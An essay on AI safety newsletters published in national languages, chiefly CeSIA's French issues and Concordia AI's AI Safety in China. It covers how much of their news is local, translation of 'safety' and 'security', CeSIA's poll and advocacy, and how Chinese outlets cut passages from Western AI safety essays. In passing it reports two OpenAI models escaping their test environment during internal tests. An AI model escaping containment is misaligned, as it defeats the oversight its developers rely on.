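# AI safety newsletters in national languages: CeSIA, Concordia AI and smaller projects

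## What these newsletters are and why people start them

An AI safety newsletter is a regular publication, usually an email, about the dangers of artificial intelligence and efforts to reduce them. Those dangers range from misuse, such as criminals using a model to find security holes in software, to people losing control of very capable systems. Companies, laboratories, courts and parliaments produce relevant news every day, and few readers have time to follow it. The editor picks a few items, summarises them, explains what a lay reader would not know and links to the originals.

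Most such newsletters are in English. A typical one is the *AI Safety Newsletter*, a regular digest for international readers published by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Its archive holds twelve issues dated between 17 June and 24 November 2026, about one a fortnight. The first of these, *AISN #75*, gives most of its space to two stories about the AI company Anthropic. One is about the US government's order restricting Anthropic's new model, and covers what the model could do, what the order required, why the company objected and what might follow for other developers. Short linked items follow under the headings Government, Industry and Civil Society. The issue is free and opens with the line "No technical background required."

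A native-language newsletter does this job in the everyday language of a national community, for readers who belong to it.

### CeSIA and Concordia AI

The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, or CeSIA, publishes an AI safety newsletter in French. According to its launch post, CeSIA was created in Paris in March 2024. A CeSIA fundraising page gives the date as May 2024 and names the founder as EffiSciences, the French association that was its first legal home. Its stated mission was to foster "a culture of AI safety" by informing people about risks and solutions. At launch it had eight employees, three freelancers and some volunteers, who divided their time between policy advice, technical research, university teaching and public outreach. The newsletter was a minor item among these activities. Under public outreach, the launch post lists an op-ed, work with nine French YouTubers and an online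 course in preparation, and it only links to the newsletter near the end.

CeSIA has stayed small. Its director, Segerie (2026), lists a team of seven in his CV, and in May 2026 the organisation advertised three more posts. The way it describes itself has changed. *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?*, an issue about the loosening of European AI rules, described it as a non-profit for training, research and the spread of information. By the time of the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* described it as an independent think tank for the prevention of major AI risks, with policy recommendations among its tasks. The newsletter therefore comes from an organisation that wants particular policies, and readers should consider its choice of news with that in mind.

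Concordia AI (安远AI) is a social enterprise, a business with a public purpose. Its *AI Safety in China #1*, from 2023, says the organisation is based in Beijing, provides expert advice, supports AI safety communities in China and promotes international cooperation. It also says Concordia AI is not affiliated with or funded by any government or political group. Concordia AI now also has an office in Singapore, according to *Brian Tse*, a profile of its founder on the website of GovAI, a research organisation he is affiliated with. Tse advises the World AI Conference and sits on the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance, so Concordia AI has access to Chinese institutions that a foreign newsletter would lack.

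Concordia AI writes for readers both in China and abroad. For readers in China, it publishes articles in Chinese through an Official Account, a channel inside the messaging app WeChat that sends articles to its subscribers. Its English newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, tells foreign readers what Chinese officials, companies and researchers are doing about AI risk. *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023), a forum post that reproduces the summary of a long Concordia report, gives the reason for this work when it describes international understanding of the subject as "limited". The newsletter's footnotes also show that it is meant for foreigners. The first issue, for example, explains what China's National Development and Reform Commission is, which few people in Beijing would need explained.

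Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, which is written for readers abroad, is still running and reached Brief #31 on 29 October 2026. It could succeed without any readers in China, so its survival isn't evidence of Chinese demand for AI safety news. CeSIA's newsletter is mainly for readers in France, but several of its 2026 issues include an English version below the French, so some of its readers may be foreign.

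### Access, and 900 million speakers

The simplest argument for a native-language newsletter is that it would reach readers whom an English digest misses. The argument assumes that many people who could use news about AI safety do not read English comfortably, that their own languages have almost no regular, careful coverage, and that they would read such coverage if someone wrote it. Osmani (2026), who started the newsletter *AI Safety en Castellano*, supports the second assumption for Spanish, reporting that there was very little rigorous material and that many of the basic texts had no official translation.

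Founders tend to support the third premise by counting speakers. The founder of an automated digest in Portuguese and Spanish says the two languages have roughly 900 million native speakers. That looks too high, since the usual estimates are about 500 million for Spanish and 250 million for Portuguese. The total gets near 900 million only if it includes people who learned either language later in life.

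The correction matters less than the fact that the figure is a count of speakers. A newsletter's reach is the number of people who receive or read it, and most speakers of a language will never hear that a given newsletter exists. English has something like 1.5 billion speakers, and the Center for AI Safety gives its newsletter's subscribers as "over 23,000", or about 15 for every million speakers. At the same rate, 750 million people would yield some 11,500 subscribers. This is not a forecast, since a lone writer would probably do worse and a language with no competing digest might do better, but it is a more sensible order of magnitude than hundreds of millions.

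One difficulty with the first premise is that the people best placed to act on AI safety news often read English already, including researchers, whose literature is in English, and many officials. CeSIA's recruitment lends this some support. In CeSIA's *How to prevent AI's 2008 moment* (2026), the advertisement for a head of policy analysis reads "French not needed", although the job includes private briefings for decision-makers, while the communications post requires fluent French and English. This suggests that French matters more for the press and the public than for expert policy work. It doesn't prove that French ministries are happy to work in English, because CeSIA advises the EU, the UN and the OECD as well as the French government.

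A defender of these newsletters can reply that people who can read English may not choose to read a newsletter in it after a day's work, and that journalists, students, parliamentary assistants and local councillors matter as readers too. Both claims are empirical, and a survey could settle much of the matter by asking subscribers what they do for a living and what they read before subscribing.

Readers can also use machine translation for free. Professional organisations already rely on it. METR, an American group that evaluates AI systems, used a language model to produce the French text of its sample safety policy, *Exemple de Cadre de Sécurité et de Sûreté*, and warns that it may contain errors. The warning is a precaution and doesn't show how many errors there are, but terminology is one place to look for them. French has *sécurité* and *sûreté* where English has "safety" and "security",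 and CeSIA notes that "safety" usually becomes *sécurité*. METR's machine translation appears to follow that convention, but CeSIA's editors do not always do so. CeSIA's July 2026 issue, *Attachez vos ceintures* ("Fasten your seatbelts"), uses *sûreté* where the English version has "safety". On this small point, the human editors have no clear advantage over machine translation.

A newsletter in a national language can be useful even to people who can translate English sources, because translation doesn't reduce how much they have to read. *Nouvelles sur l'IA de novembre 2025* (Moonz, 2025) is part of a monthly series on LinuxFr.org, a French site about free software. The site's users can presumably run a browser translator, and many presumably read English, but some had said they were finding it hard to follow AI. Moonz therefore selects from the very long weekly newsletter of the American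 writer Zvi Mowshowitz and summarises it in French, with almost no research of his own. Those readers needed someone to choose the news for them. This is a single case, and language models can also select and summarise, so this reason for starting a newsletter holds only as long as readers prefer an editor's choices to a machine's.

### News about one's own country

The second argument is for local framing, which means choosing, ordering and explaining the news by its bearing on the reader's own country. People act on AI policy mostly through their own institutions. A reader in Lyon can write to a deputy in the National Assembly or to a member of the European Parliament, but has no US senator. English digests lean towards events in the United States, as the government news in *AISN #75* did. CeSIA, by contrast, led in July 2026 with the European Commission's new power, from 2 August, to enforce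 the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. Two months earlier, CeSIA's *Téléphone rouge* had an item on the appearance of Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, before the National Assembly.

If the premises are right, machine translation can't replace these newsletters either, because a flawless French version of *AISN #75* would still be largely about Washington.

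National journalists already cover national politics, which weakens the case for these newsletters. CeSIA, for example, took its item on Mensch from LCP, the French parliamentary television channel. Someone who reads an English digest and a decent French newspaper may miss little. The reply has to be that newsletters connect what the other two report separately. The newspaper reports the hearing or the regulation, the digest reports that a model has escaped from its test environment, and the newsletter explains how they are related. One can count how often editors do this by reading the issues, but finding out whether readers understand more as a result would take a survey or an experiment.

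The argument for local framing is also incomplete, because a newsletter can select local content without being written in the local language. CeSIA's English versions have the same French and European slant as the originals, and *AI Safety in China* is entirely about one country but isn't written in its language. Justifying a newsletter in French still requires the claim about access.

### Public opinion and policy

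CeSIA has a more political reason for addressing the public. "Policymakers are not isolated from public opinion," it wrote at its launch, adding that the worries of their families, colleagues and communities often sway them. By this reasoning, a newsletter in the national language can help to change national policy because it makes its readers more aware of AI risk, those readers influence the people around them, and politicians respond to what they hear from people close to them. Each of these causal steps could fail separately.

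The evidence hardest to reconcile with the last step is a poll that CeSIA commissioned from OpinionWay. CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*, published in May 2026, reports that only 8% of French respondents wanted to speed up the development of AI, while 42% wanted to slow it sharply or pause it temporarily. Asked what should guide AI, 62% chose safety, rights and ethics, and 21% chose performance and innovation. French policy had gone the other way. President Macron had promised acceleration at the Paris summit in February 2025, and France was backing a regulation to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by nearly two years. CeSIA described a considerable gap between what citizens think and what politicians do. If the public already agrees with CeSIA and the government does not follow, persuading more of the public looks like a poor use of time.

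One objection is that a poll of this kind measures agreement rather than priority. Someone may tell an interviewer that AI should slow down but never think of it when voting, and politicians can safely ignore such a view. In its May 2026 recruitment post, CeSIA calls the gap "large, and underexploited", which suggests that it now hopes to use existing opinion more than to create it. That is reasonable, but it requires a different kind of newsletter, one that gets readers to act on views they already hold or gives journalists and political staff figures to quote.

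A newsletter can do little to change mass opinion. By contrast, CeSIA reports that a YouTube video it contributed to drew more than three million views in a month. The political argument is more plausible if a newsletter has a few hundred well-placed subscribers, but then the earlier objection applies again, since well-placed people are the most likely to read English.

### Community, learning and the rival uses of time

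The remaining reasons concern the people who write a newsletter and those who gather around it. Osmani saw sharing what he learned, in his own language, as the best way to understand it better. This is believable, but the benefit doesn't depend on anyone subscribing, so it cannot justify a newsletter as public communication. It also applies only when a person does the reading and writing.

The community argument for these newsletters is that people interested in AI safety are thinly scattered outside the main English-speaking centres, and regular news of events and vacancies helps them find one another. CeSIA's issues end with a section of such news. But courses build communities more directly, and their results are easier to count. By 2024, according to CeSIA, its founders' teaching and training in France had reached more than 1,000 students in two years and steered over 30 people towards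 careers in the field. ML4Good, the ten-day training camp they started, has since run more than 20 times in Europe, Latin America and elsewhere, according to Segerie. Some of those people may well have found a course through a newsletter, but confirming this would require asking them.

On CeSIA's 2024 fundraising page, AI safety researcher Neel Nanda asked whether such a small, new organisation was trying to do too much by taking on advocacy, research and training at once. Florent Berthet replied for CeSIA that it might have to narrow its focus, but that the activities helped one another and more than fifteen volunteers added capacity. Public awareness work, including the newsletter, took about half of one employee's time and involved three or four volunteers. Berthet expected to learn within weeks which methods worked and was prepared to drop some.

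The newsletter survived, and by late 2025 CeSIA had a head of editorial. This shows that CeSIA thought the newsletter was worth the effort, but not that it worked. The alternatives to a newsletter had also grown more ambitious. CeSIA's *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines* (2025) asked donors for $150,000 to spend the first half of 2026 seeking international limits on dangerous AI, with trips to New York and Geneva to find a government willing to sponsor them. Such diplomatic meetings reach officials in person and largely in English. A newsletter costs far less and, if people open it, can reach those who would never attend them.

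## What the French and English issues contain

CeSIA's issue on the New Delhi AI summit of February 2026, *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI"), has a layout that later issues broadly keep. It opens with a five-paragraph essay, followed by four sections of single-sentence news items that each end with the name of a source. *Nouvelles frontières* covers new AI capabilities, *Pièces à conviction* ("exhibits", as in a trial) risks and harms, *Cadre légal* law, and *Géopolitique de l'IA* rivalry and cooperation. A few lines on CeSIA's own activities come next, followed by an English version of the whole issue.

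### How much of the news is local

The essay is about the summit's final declaration, which sets out seven "chakras", or pillars, for the development of AI. CeSIA counted the word "voluntary" fifteen times in the declaration. It contrasts this with recent statements by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in favour of some international oversight, and argues for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets nuclear safety standards and sends inspectors. It partly blames the weak text on the Trump administration, which rejects global governance of AI.

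France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026, appears only at the end. It had announced that it wanted a global consensus on AI safety. Switzerland, the host of the next summit in 2027, had said it would return to governance and had called Geneva "the epicenter of multilateralism".

Of the 14 items in the news sections, 13 cite an English-language source, such as CNBC, *TIME* or Anthropic itself. The other cites *Le Monde* for a story about the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic over military uses of its model Claude. Twelve of the 14 concern American companies, politics or markets, and the remaining two concern Chinese models and Indian data centres. None is about France or the European Union, so the only local framing in this issue is a sentence or two at the end of the essay.

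The same count for three later issues gives a similar picture.

| Issue | Subject of the essay | News items | Items citing a French-language source | Items about France or the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi, February 2026 | The summit | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| OpinionWay poll, May 2026 | French opinion on AI | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| *Téléphone rouge*, May 2026 | Talks between the US and China | 13 | 3 or 4 | 2 |
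| *Attachez vos ceintures*, July 2026 | Enforcing the EU's AI Act | 16 | 3 to 5 | 0 |

The figures are given as ranges because Vatican News and France 24 publish in several languages. Three of the 56 items are about France or the EU. Four issues are a small sample, and others may include more such items. For example, CeSIA's *L'enfer est pavé de bonnes inventions*, also from 2026, has a billion-euro fundraising in Paris among its headline stories.

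A source's language is a poor guide to which part of the world a story is about. In *Téléphone rouge*, CeSIA cites the French business daily *Les Échos* for OpenAI's plans to go public. In July it cites the Belgian broadcaster RTBF for the two OpenAI models that escaped their test environment, and *La Presse* of Montreal for Chinese rules on AI companions. The one European item in the poll issue, a warning by European lawmakers that EU law can't cope with AI hacking, comes from Politico.

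*Téléphone rouge* also departs from the pattern of the New Delhi issue, as its essay has almost no local content but its legal news has some. Six members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission asking for more money and staff for the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. Arthur Mensch of Mistral told the National Assembly that he feared unemployment, inflation driven by energy demand, and excessive European regulation.

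Judging by these counts, a machine translation of an American digest could nearly replace the news sections of a French newsletter. The essays would be harder to replace, at least when they are about Europe. In July CeSIA began with CS-25, the European standard for large aircraft, under which any failure that could bring down the plane must have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. It then pointed out that a pressure cooker or a bag of cement needs third-party certification before sale in Europe, whereas the makers of AI models evaluate themselves. This explains a gap in European law to someone who knows nothing about AI, which a digest written for Americans would have little reason to do.

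Other essays cover American stories with the same care. CeSIA's *Le Bon, la Brute et le Truand*, named after the French title of *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, retells the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as a western, with Anthropic's chief executive as a principled bounty hunter. The essay explains the dispute to lay readers, but nothing in it is specific to a French audience.

Local framing also appears in the details within a story. In the poll issue, CeSIA explains that NIST is the American federal agency for technology standards, but in *Téléphone rouge* it does not explain what the National Assembly is. An American editor would explain the Assembly instead of NIST.

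### The English versions

The English version of the New Delhi issue has the same 14 items as the French, but two are swapped. The French version puts former xAI employees' complaints about safety under risks and Anthropic's retreat from a safety pledge under law, while the English version does the reverse. Neither story is really about law, so the swap looks more like a layout accident than a choice made for foreign readers.

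A few details differ. In the French issue, an imagined financial crisis in 2028 sends stock market indices plunging, while the English issue gives a fall of 38% in the S&P 500. Only the English issue names the subscription plans affected by OpenAI's test of advertising in ChatGPT. The French issue describes a forecast about the "Epoch Capabilities Index", a ranking by the research group Epoch AI, as a forecast about the world's three best-performing models. This is easier to read but less exact, since other rankings might order the models differently.

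The later translations contain some slips. In the poll issue, the French describes distrust of a race for *puissance brute* (raw power), which the English translates as "raw computing power". *Téléphone rouge* reports that the White House backed away from a plan to examine advanced models before release, citing the risk of overregulation. The English version reports the reversal without the reason. In July, the French calls AI development a race that nobody has an interest in winning under present safety guarantees. The English phrase, "nobody stands to win", is closer to a prediction.

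The English versions are translations with very little adaptation, though this would not mislead a reader badly. One small exception is the added word "French" where Mensch testifies before "the *French* National Assembly", but the English keeps the explanation of the American standards agency that CeSIA wrote for readers in France. Foreign readers can learn from these texts what a French organisation thinks about AI, but much less about how France is governed.

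### Reporting and campaigning

CeSIA's essays usually start from an event and end with something CeSIA wants. The New Delhi essay ends with the Global Call for AI Red Lines, CeSIA's campaign for international bans on the most dangerous uses of AI. CeSIA assumes that industry leaders and scientists agree on the need for a binding global framework, but the quotations it gives don't establish this. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the world "may need" something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted dialogue and, "ideally", a minimal set of shared standards. Of the three leaders quoted, only Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke of a treaty with a means of verifying it. CeSIA's evidence about scientists is a statement by 145 professors in Germany, which it presents as an echo of its own appeal.

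The July essay leads up to an open letter of 9 July in which CeSIA, six other European organisations, several leading researchers and one of the AI Act's two lead negotiators in the European Parliament asked the Commission to enforce the Act. CeSIA gives the essential facts, including fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue. It then answers three complaints about regulation, but readers would benefit from an opponent's replies. For example, CeSIA argues that the Act can't have caused Europe's lag in AI because it did not exist when ChatGPT came out and carried no penalties until August 2026. But the Commission had published its proposal in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT, and companies plan for rules they expect. The essay also uses the escaped OpenAI models to show what happens without independent evaluation. The models escaped during OpenAI's own internal tests, and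 it isn't obvious that requiring a certificate before sale would have prevented this.

The OpinionWay poll is the most original local content in the four issues, since an English digest is unlikely to commission a survey of the French. CeSIA also has its largest stake in this item, because it paid for the poll, reported the results and listed international red lines first among the measures tested. Besides the figures on the pace of AI, CeSIA reports that 78% of respondents worried about AI helping to design chemical or biological weapons and 75% about losing control of some systems. Nearly eight in ten supported international agreements to ban uses and capabilities that threaten life or basic rights.

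The issue doesn't give the sample size, the fieldwork dates or the full questions. A typical national sample of about a thousand people would have a margin of error of around three percentage points, much smaller than the gap between the 8% for acceleration and the 42% for a slowdown or pause. The missing wording matters more, because those two groups make up only half the respondents and CeSIA doesn't report what the other half chose. If most of them wanted the present pace, the public is less hostile to AI than the headline suggests. The question on what should guide AI combined safety, rights and ethics in a single answer, so the 62% who chose it may include people who cared about rights but had no view on safety.

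Another set of French figures shows how much the results depend on the question asked. Confrontations Europe (2025) reports that 73% of French people consider AI essential to the economic competitiveness of France and the EU, and that 70% want vocational courses to include AI training. Someone can hold these views and still want AI to slow down, but a reader who saw both sets of figures would probably hesitate to accept CeSIA's conclusion that France has a "democratic mandate" to act on AI at the G7.

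CeSIA discloses its involvement, naming itself as the poll's sponsor and a signatory of the letter, though only one of the four issues, the New Delhi one, opens by describing CeSIA as a think tank. Readers get an account by people who took part in the events. In July, for instance, CeSIA reported its own analysis of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation, 73% of which cited safety. But readers seldom see the other side's best argument, and they have to work out for themselves which parts are news.

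### How Concordia AI explains China

The first issue of *AI Safety in China* (2023), Concordia AI's newsletter for foreign readers, opens with five key takeaways and then covers six developments, two each in international governance, domestic governance and technical research. Each item has a "Background" section, followed by an account of the speech, regulation or paper. Five then have an "Implications" section, so readers can usually tell Concordia's opinion from its reporting.

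One Concordia item covers a speech at the Zhongguancun Forum by Robin Li, the head of the Chinese internet company Baidu, about the danger of losing control of advanced AI. The background explains that Zhongguancun is Beijing's technology district and that Xi Jinping had sent the forum a congratulatory letter. Li called for rules inspired by a "community of common destiny for humankind". A foreigner might take the phrase for Li's own idealism, so Concordia explains that it is one of Xi's foreign policy slogans. Under "Implications", Concordia says the speech "could signal" openness to working with foreign developers on safety.

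Foreign readers most need help judging how much weight a statement carries. The same issue covers a draft AI law by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The draft would require permits for the riskiest kinds of AI and require that humans be able to take over from them at any point. Without guidance, a foreign reader could easily mistake it for a government bill. Concordia calls it non-official and adds in a footnote that the academy, though prominent, is not generally thought to be a key influence on AI policy.

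Later issues also explain who people are and what idioms mean. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) identifies an official named Ding, who had spoken at Davos, as one of the country's top seven leaders. Ding had warned that global competition in AI was a "gray rhino", which the issue explains is a highly probable but neglected threat.

The first issue gives Chinese names in both characters and the Latin alphabet, and labels many links "En" or "Ch" to show whether the text is in English or Chinese. Many Chinese names are spelled the same in Latin letters, so ZHANG Jun is hard to search for and 张军 is somewhat easier. The Chinese links let readers check a translation or ask someone else to. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* still has both features.

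Even with this apparatus, Concordia's choice of what to cover can mislead readers. Concordia wrote in the first issue that it would focus on China's role in reducing AI risks, especially extreme ones. Li's speech was largely about the benefits of AI, as Concordia acknowledges, but the headline is about his warning. Concordia also notes that the draft law mainly aims to promote innovation, but analyses only how it treats the most serious risks. These admissions are fair to the reader, but someone who read only the headlines would think that Chinese leaders talk about losing control of AI more than they do.

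By the autumn of 2026, Concordia AI was calling its regular issues "Briefs". The first issue had only a number as its title, gave four subjects equal weight, and carried the byline "Written by Concordia AI". For Brief #31, Concordia AI named two writers, Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad, and chose one main story, "What China's new AI export controls really mean". The title adds that the controls are "not the end of open weight", meaning models that anyone can download and run. The issue also lists two smaller subjects: limits on the use of the Chinese model Kimi for cyberattacks, and AI's effect on employment.

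The new title is written for readers who have already heard about the controls and may have drawn the wrong conclusion. Many foreigners had expected a crackdown. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes speculation since January 2025 that Beijing would eventually force its companies to close their models. In 2023 Concordia mostly had to tell foreigners that Chinese debates about AI risk existed, and by 2026 it also had to correct their beliefs about those debates.

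The explanations have become shorter too. The first issue has footnotes on two government ministries. A later issue, Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, explains TC260 in the sentence that introduces it, as "one of China's most important AI standard-setting bodies". The subtitle of Brief #29 uses "TC260" without explanation, which suits regular subscribers better than newcomers. Assessments also now appear closer to the facts they concern. One of the key takeaways in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* is that a revised cybersecurity law added a clause on AI "without introducing any new legal requirements", so a busy reader can see from one line that the change is minor.

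### Safety, security and 安全

In English, "safety" usually means preventing harm from accidents or from a system's own behaviour, and "security" means protection against people who intend harm. French has no such settled distinction, because different industries use *sécurité* and *sûreté* in opposite ways. *Baromètre ASNR 2025* (Lutun, 2025), a survey report by France's nuclear regulator, uses *sûreté nucléaire* for nuclear safety. In aviation, *sécurité* means safety, as in the French name of the European aviation safety agency, and *sûreté* means protection against hijackers and bombs.

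French writing about AI has the same confusion between *sécurité* and *sûreté*. CeSIA has *sécurité* in its name, but in *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* it calls the International AI Safety Report a report on *sûreté*. The report's chair, Bengio (2024), uses *sécurité* for it on the French pages of his website. In the July essay, CeSIA credits the growth of aviation to its *normes de sûreté*, clearly meaning safety standards, but a French airport manager might think first of security measures such as baggage screening.

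The distinction between safety and security can disappear when French writers use *sécurité* for both. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to signal a greater focus on crime and national security. CeSIA's French name for it, *institut britannique de sécurité de l'IA*, fits both names, so a French reader could miss the change. CeSIA's translators had to choose an English name, and used the old one in May 2026 and "AI security institute" in July.

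Chinese has the same difficulty in a stronger form, because the ordinary word 安全 (*ānquán*) means both safety and security. The first issue of *AI Safety in China* quotes the Chinese ambassador to the United Nations as saying "safety is the bottom line that must be upheld". If the word means safety here, the ambassador is asking that AI systems not cause harm, whoever builds them, but if it means security, the sentence could be about protecting the state from foreign attack or dependence on foreign technology. The rest of the speech supports Concordia AI's choice of "safety", since the ambassador also wanted humanity to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

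Context doesn't always show whether 安全 means "safe" or "secure". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025) discusses an essay on national security that repeats an official slogan. Concordia first translates the slogan as "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable". A few lines later it drops "secure" and reads the slogan as a sign that the writer worries about losing control of AI. That evidence is weaker if "secure" is kept, because Chinese officials have long used "secure and controllable" for technology that foreigners can't spy on or cut off. In its first issue, Concordia printed the Chinese characters beside the words for "emergent" and "truthful and accurate". Doing the same for 安全 wherever an argument depends on it would warn readers that the English word is partly the translator's choice.

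## How AI safety writing reaches Chinese readers on WeChat

In China, AI safety newsletters usually reach readers through WeChat, the app most people use to send messages, read articles and share news with friends and family. *The WeChat AI Field Guide*, a reading list from the English-language China newsletter ChinaTalk, compares WeChat's Official Accounts to Substack, which hosts many English newsletters. Anyone can open an account, and its articles appear in subscribers' feeds. Ministries, newspapers and companies all have accounts, so news about AI appears alongside a subscriber's other reading. WeChat shows each article's view count, up to 100,000, but not the account's number of subscribers.

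Email would be a poor substitute mainly because readers share WeChat articles in the chats where they already talk to each other, whereas an emailed newsletter goes to an inbox that many Chinese readers probably open only for work. Email does let editors take their list of addresses to another service, while a WeChat account's subscribers stay with WeChat's owner, Tencent, which can delete an article or close the account. WeChat is also a poor place for debate. ChinaTalk notes that accounts often restrict comments, and sends readers who want discussion to sites such as Zhihu, where users answer one another's questions.

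The best-known WeChat accounts about AI are commercial. AI Era (新智元) and Synced (机器之心), both founded in 2015, each have millions of followers. ChinaTalk says AI Era mixes repackaged Western stories with explanations of new research and does little original reporting, while Synced follows research more closely than general technology publications do. Both accounts already do some of what a native-language newsletter would do, although neither specialises in safety.

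### Four Western essays in Chinese

During a fellowship at GovAI, Calvin Duff studied how such outlets treat Western writing about AI risk. AI Frontiers published his results as *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026). He collected 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed at least one of four essays that predict superintelligent AI within a few years. "Situational Awareness", by Leopold Aschenbrenner, calls for a government project to keep the United States ahead. "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states may deter one another from building superintelligence. "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, tells the story of a race between the United States and China. "The Adolescence of Technology", by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sets out the main risks of powerful AI and possible defences.

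| Essay | Chinese articles | Estimated total readership |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence Strategy" | 6 | hundreds of thousands |
| "Situational Awareness" | 13 | hundreds of thousands |
| "AI 2027" | over 20 | over 1 million |
| "The Adolescence of Technology" | over 20 | over 1 million |

Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more. The busiest discussions were on Zhihu, where threads about "AI 2027" drew nearly 200,000 views and threads about Amodei's essay nearly 280,000. Some of the attention had little to do with safety. For example, "Situational Awareness" had a second wave of coverage about a year after it came out because Aschenbrenner's hedge fund was doing well.

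Commercial outlets provided most of the coverage. Sina Finance, Xueqiu, *21st Century Business Herald* and Wall Street News (华尔街见闻), a financial news service, covered all four essays extensively. Duff found only two state-affiliated bodies that did so at all. The news site The Paper picked up "AI 2027" and "The Adolescence of Technology", and a think tank discussed "Superintelligence Strategy".

Duff classed about 52 of the 61 sources (85%) as neutral, meaning they took no position on what they described. He calls the overall pattern "serious, sympathetic engagement", but neutral coverage isn't necessarily sympathetic. An account that repackages foreign stories every day may take no position simply because that is the quickest way to write them up. Some of Duff's examples do show sympathy. One Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner while the front of their car is already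 over a cliff. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, AI Era published an earnest summary that called him "gentle and elegant", although he is a prominent supporter of American controls on chip exports to China.

The readership figures count page views, so someone who opened five articles about "AI 2027" for a few seconds each counts five times. Even a million separate readers would be fewer than one in a thousand people in China. Duff started with four famous essays and looked for coverage of them, so his sample can't show how much Chinese AI news is about safety, or how Chinese outlets treat Western work by less famous people.

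He also did not measure any change in belief or policy. He suggests that writers at AI Era and Synced may influence officials and AI company staff, and cites Matt Sheehan's research on how Chinese academics, journalists and corporate researchers bring international debates into regulation. This is plausible, but showing that an article influenced a rule would require interviewing the people who draft the rules, or at least comparing their drafts with earlier articles. Knowing about a risk also may not make people want to slow AI development. In *Chinese AI*, an October 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, described a survey of the Chinese public. Respondents accepted that very advanced AI could threaten human existence but still wanted it developed, because they thought the risks were largely controllable.

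### What translators leave out

All four essays discuss competition between the United States and China at length, but only 43% of Duff's sources mentioned it, usually in passing. It came up in 60% of the articles on "AI 2027" (roughly a dozen) and 18% of those on "The Adolescence of Technology" (roughly four), so both percentages reflect small numbers. Together, these figures imply that about half the articles on the other two essays mentioned it.

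The alterations range from changed wording to the removal of a whole theme. A Chinese headhunting firm translated "CCP", the Chinese Communist Party, as "large state entities". AI Era published a timeline of "AI 2027" that omitted all the events in China. Wall Street News translated nearly all of Amodei's essay, including his general discussion of how authoritarian governments might misuse AI, but left out the paragraph that singles out the CCP as a threat.

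36Kr, a Chinese business news outlet, made heavier cuts when it translated an article by Zilan Qian on why American companies build AI girlfriends and Chinese companies build AI boyfriends. Qian listed the changes for ChinaTalk. 36Kr wrote its own introduction and dropped her comparison of American and Chinese regulation. It also cut a section that linked the Chinese government's interest in AI boyfriends to the country's low birth rate and to official use of the label "leftover women" for unmarried women. The translation still mentions the stigma of the label, but not who created it. 36Kr removed a passage on whether a Chinese companion app could become a security threat to the United States, and condensed the details about sexual content. It translated "inside the Great Firewall", a reference to China's internet controls, as "inside the Great Wall".

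Qian guessed that 36Kr made the cuts partly because of political sensitivity and partly because the article was too long. Length could explain the missing comparison of regulations, but not the Great Wall substitution, which saves almost no space. Length also doesn't explain Wall Street News's omission well. It translated nearly all of a long essay, so dropping one paragraph saved little space, and it would be a strange coincidence if that paragraph were the one about the CCP.

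Audience interest explains more. Duff thinks readers of technology accounts care more about what AI will be able to do than about geopolitics, which would help explain why "Superintelligence Strategy" had only six articles. But deterrence between states is both sensitive and dry for these readers, so either the sensitivity or a lack of interest could explain the low count. The gap between 60% and 18% is also ambiguous. The plot of "AI 2027" is a race between two countries, so a summary that left it out would be hard to follow, whereas an editor can cut China from Amodei's list of risks and still have an article.

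Self-censorship is the best explanation for the changed words and the missing paragraph. Duff doubts that the state ordered the omissions, because the original essays are freely accessible in China and some outlets discussed China's part in them. This is good evidence that there was no specific order, but weaker evidence that editors feel free to publish such material. The authorities may tolerate an English text that few people can read but object to the same text in Chinese, and an editor who expects trouble will cut passages without being told to.

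The omissions also weaken one of Duff's conclusions. He sees the coverage as an opportunity for cooperation between the two countries, because it increases mutual understanding of AI risks. Chinese readers learn from it what Western authors fear from AI. But they often don't learn that some of those authors also fear the Chinese government, which they would need to know to understand why Amodei wants to restrict chip sales to China.

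### What is left for a specialist

Duff's findings can support arguments both for and against native-language newsletters. The argument against is that Chinese readers don't need one, since large commercial accounts carried Amodei's warnings within a day, to more people than a small organisation could hope to reach. Universities also translate AI safety writing. Tsinghua University's school of public policy published a full Chinese translation of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), a *Science* paper co-written by several Tsinghua professors.

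On the other view, commercial accounts leave plenty for a specialist to cover. They follow famous authors, so they are likely to miss important AI safety material that has no famous author, such as test results, technical standards, companies' safety policies and corrections to earlier findings. An account that depends on fresh news also has little reason to return to "AI 2027" a year later and check which of its predictions came true. This is the stronger argument for a specialist because it doesn't assume that commercial editors mislead anyone.

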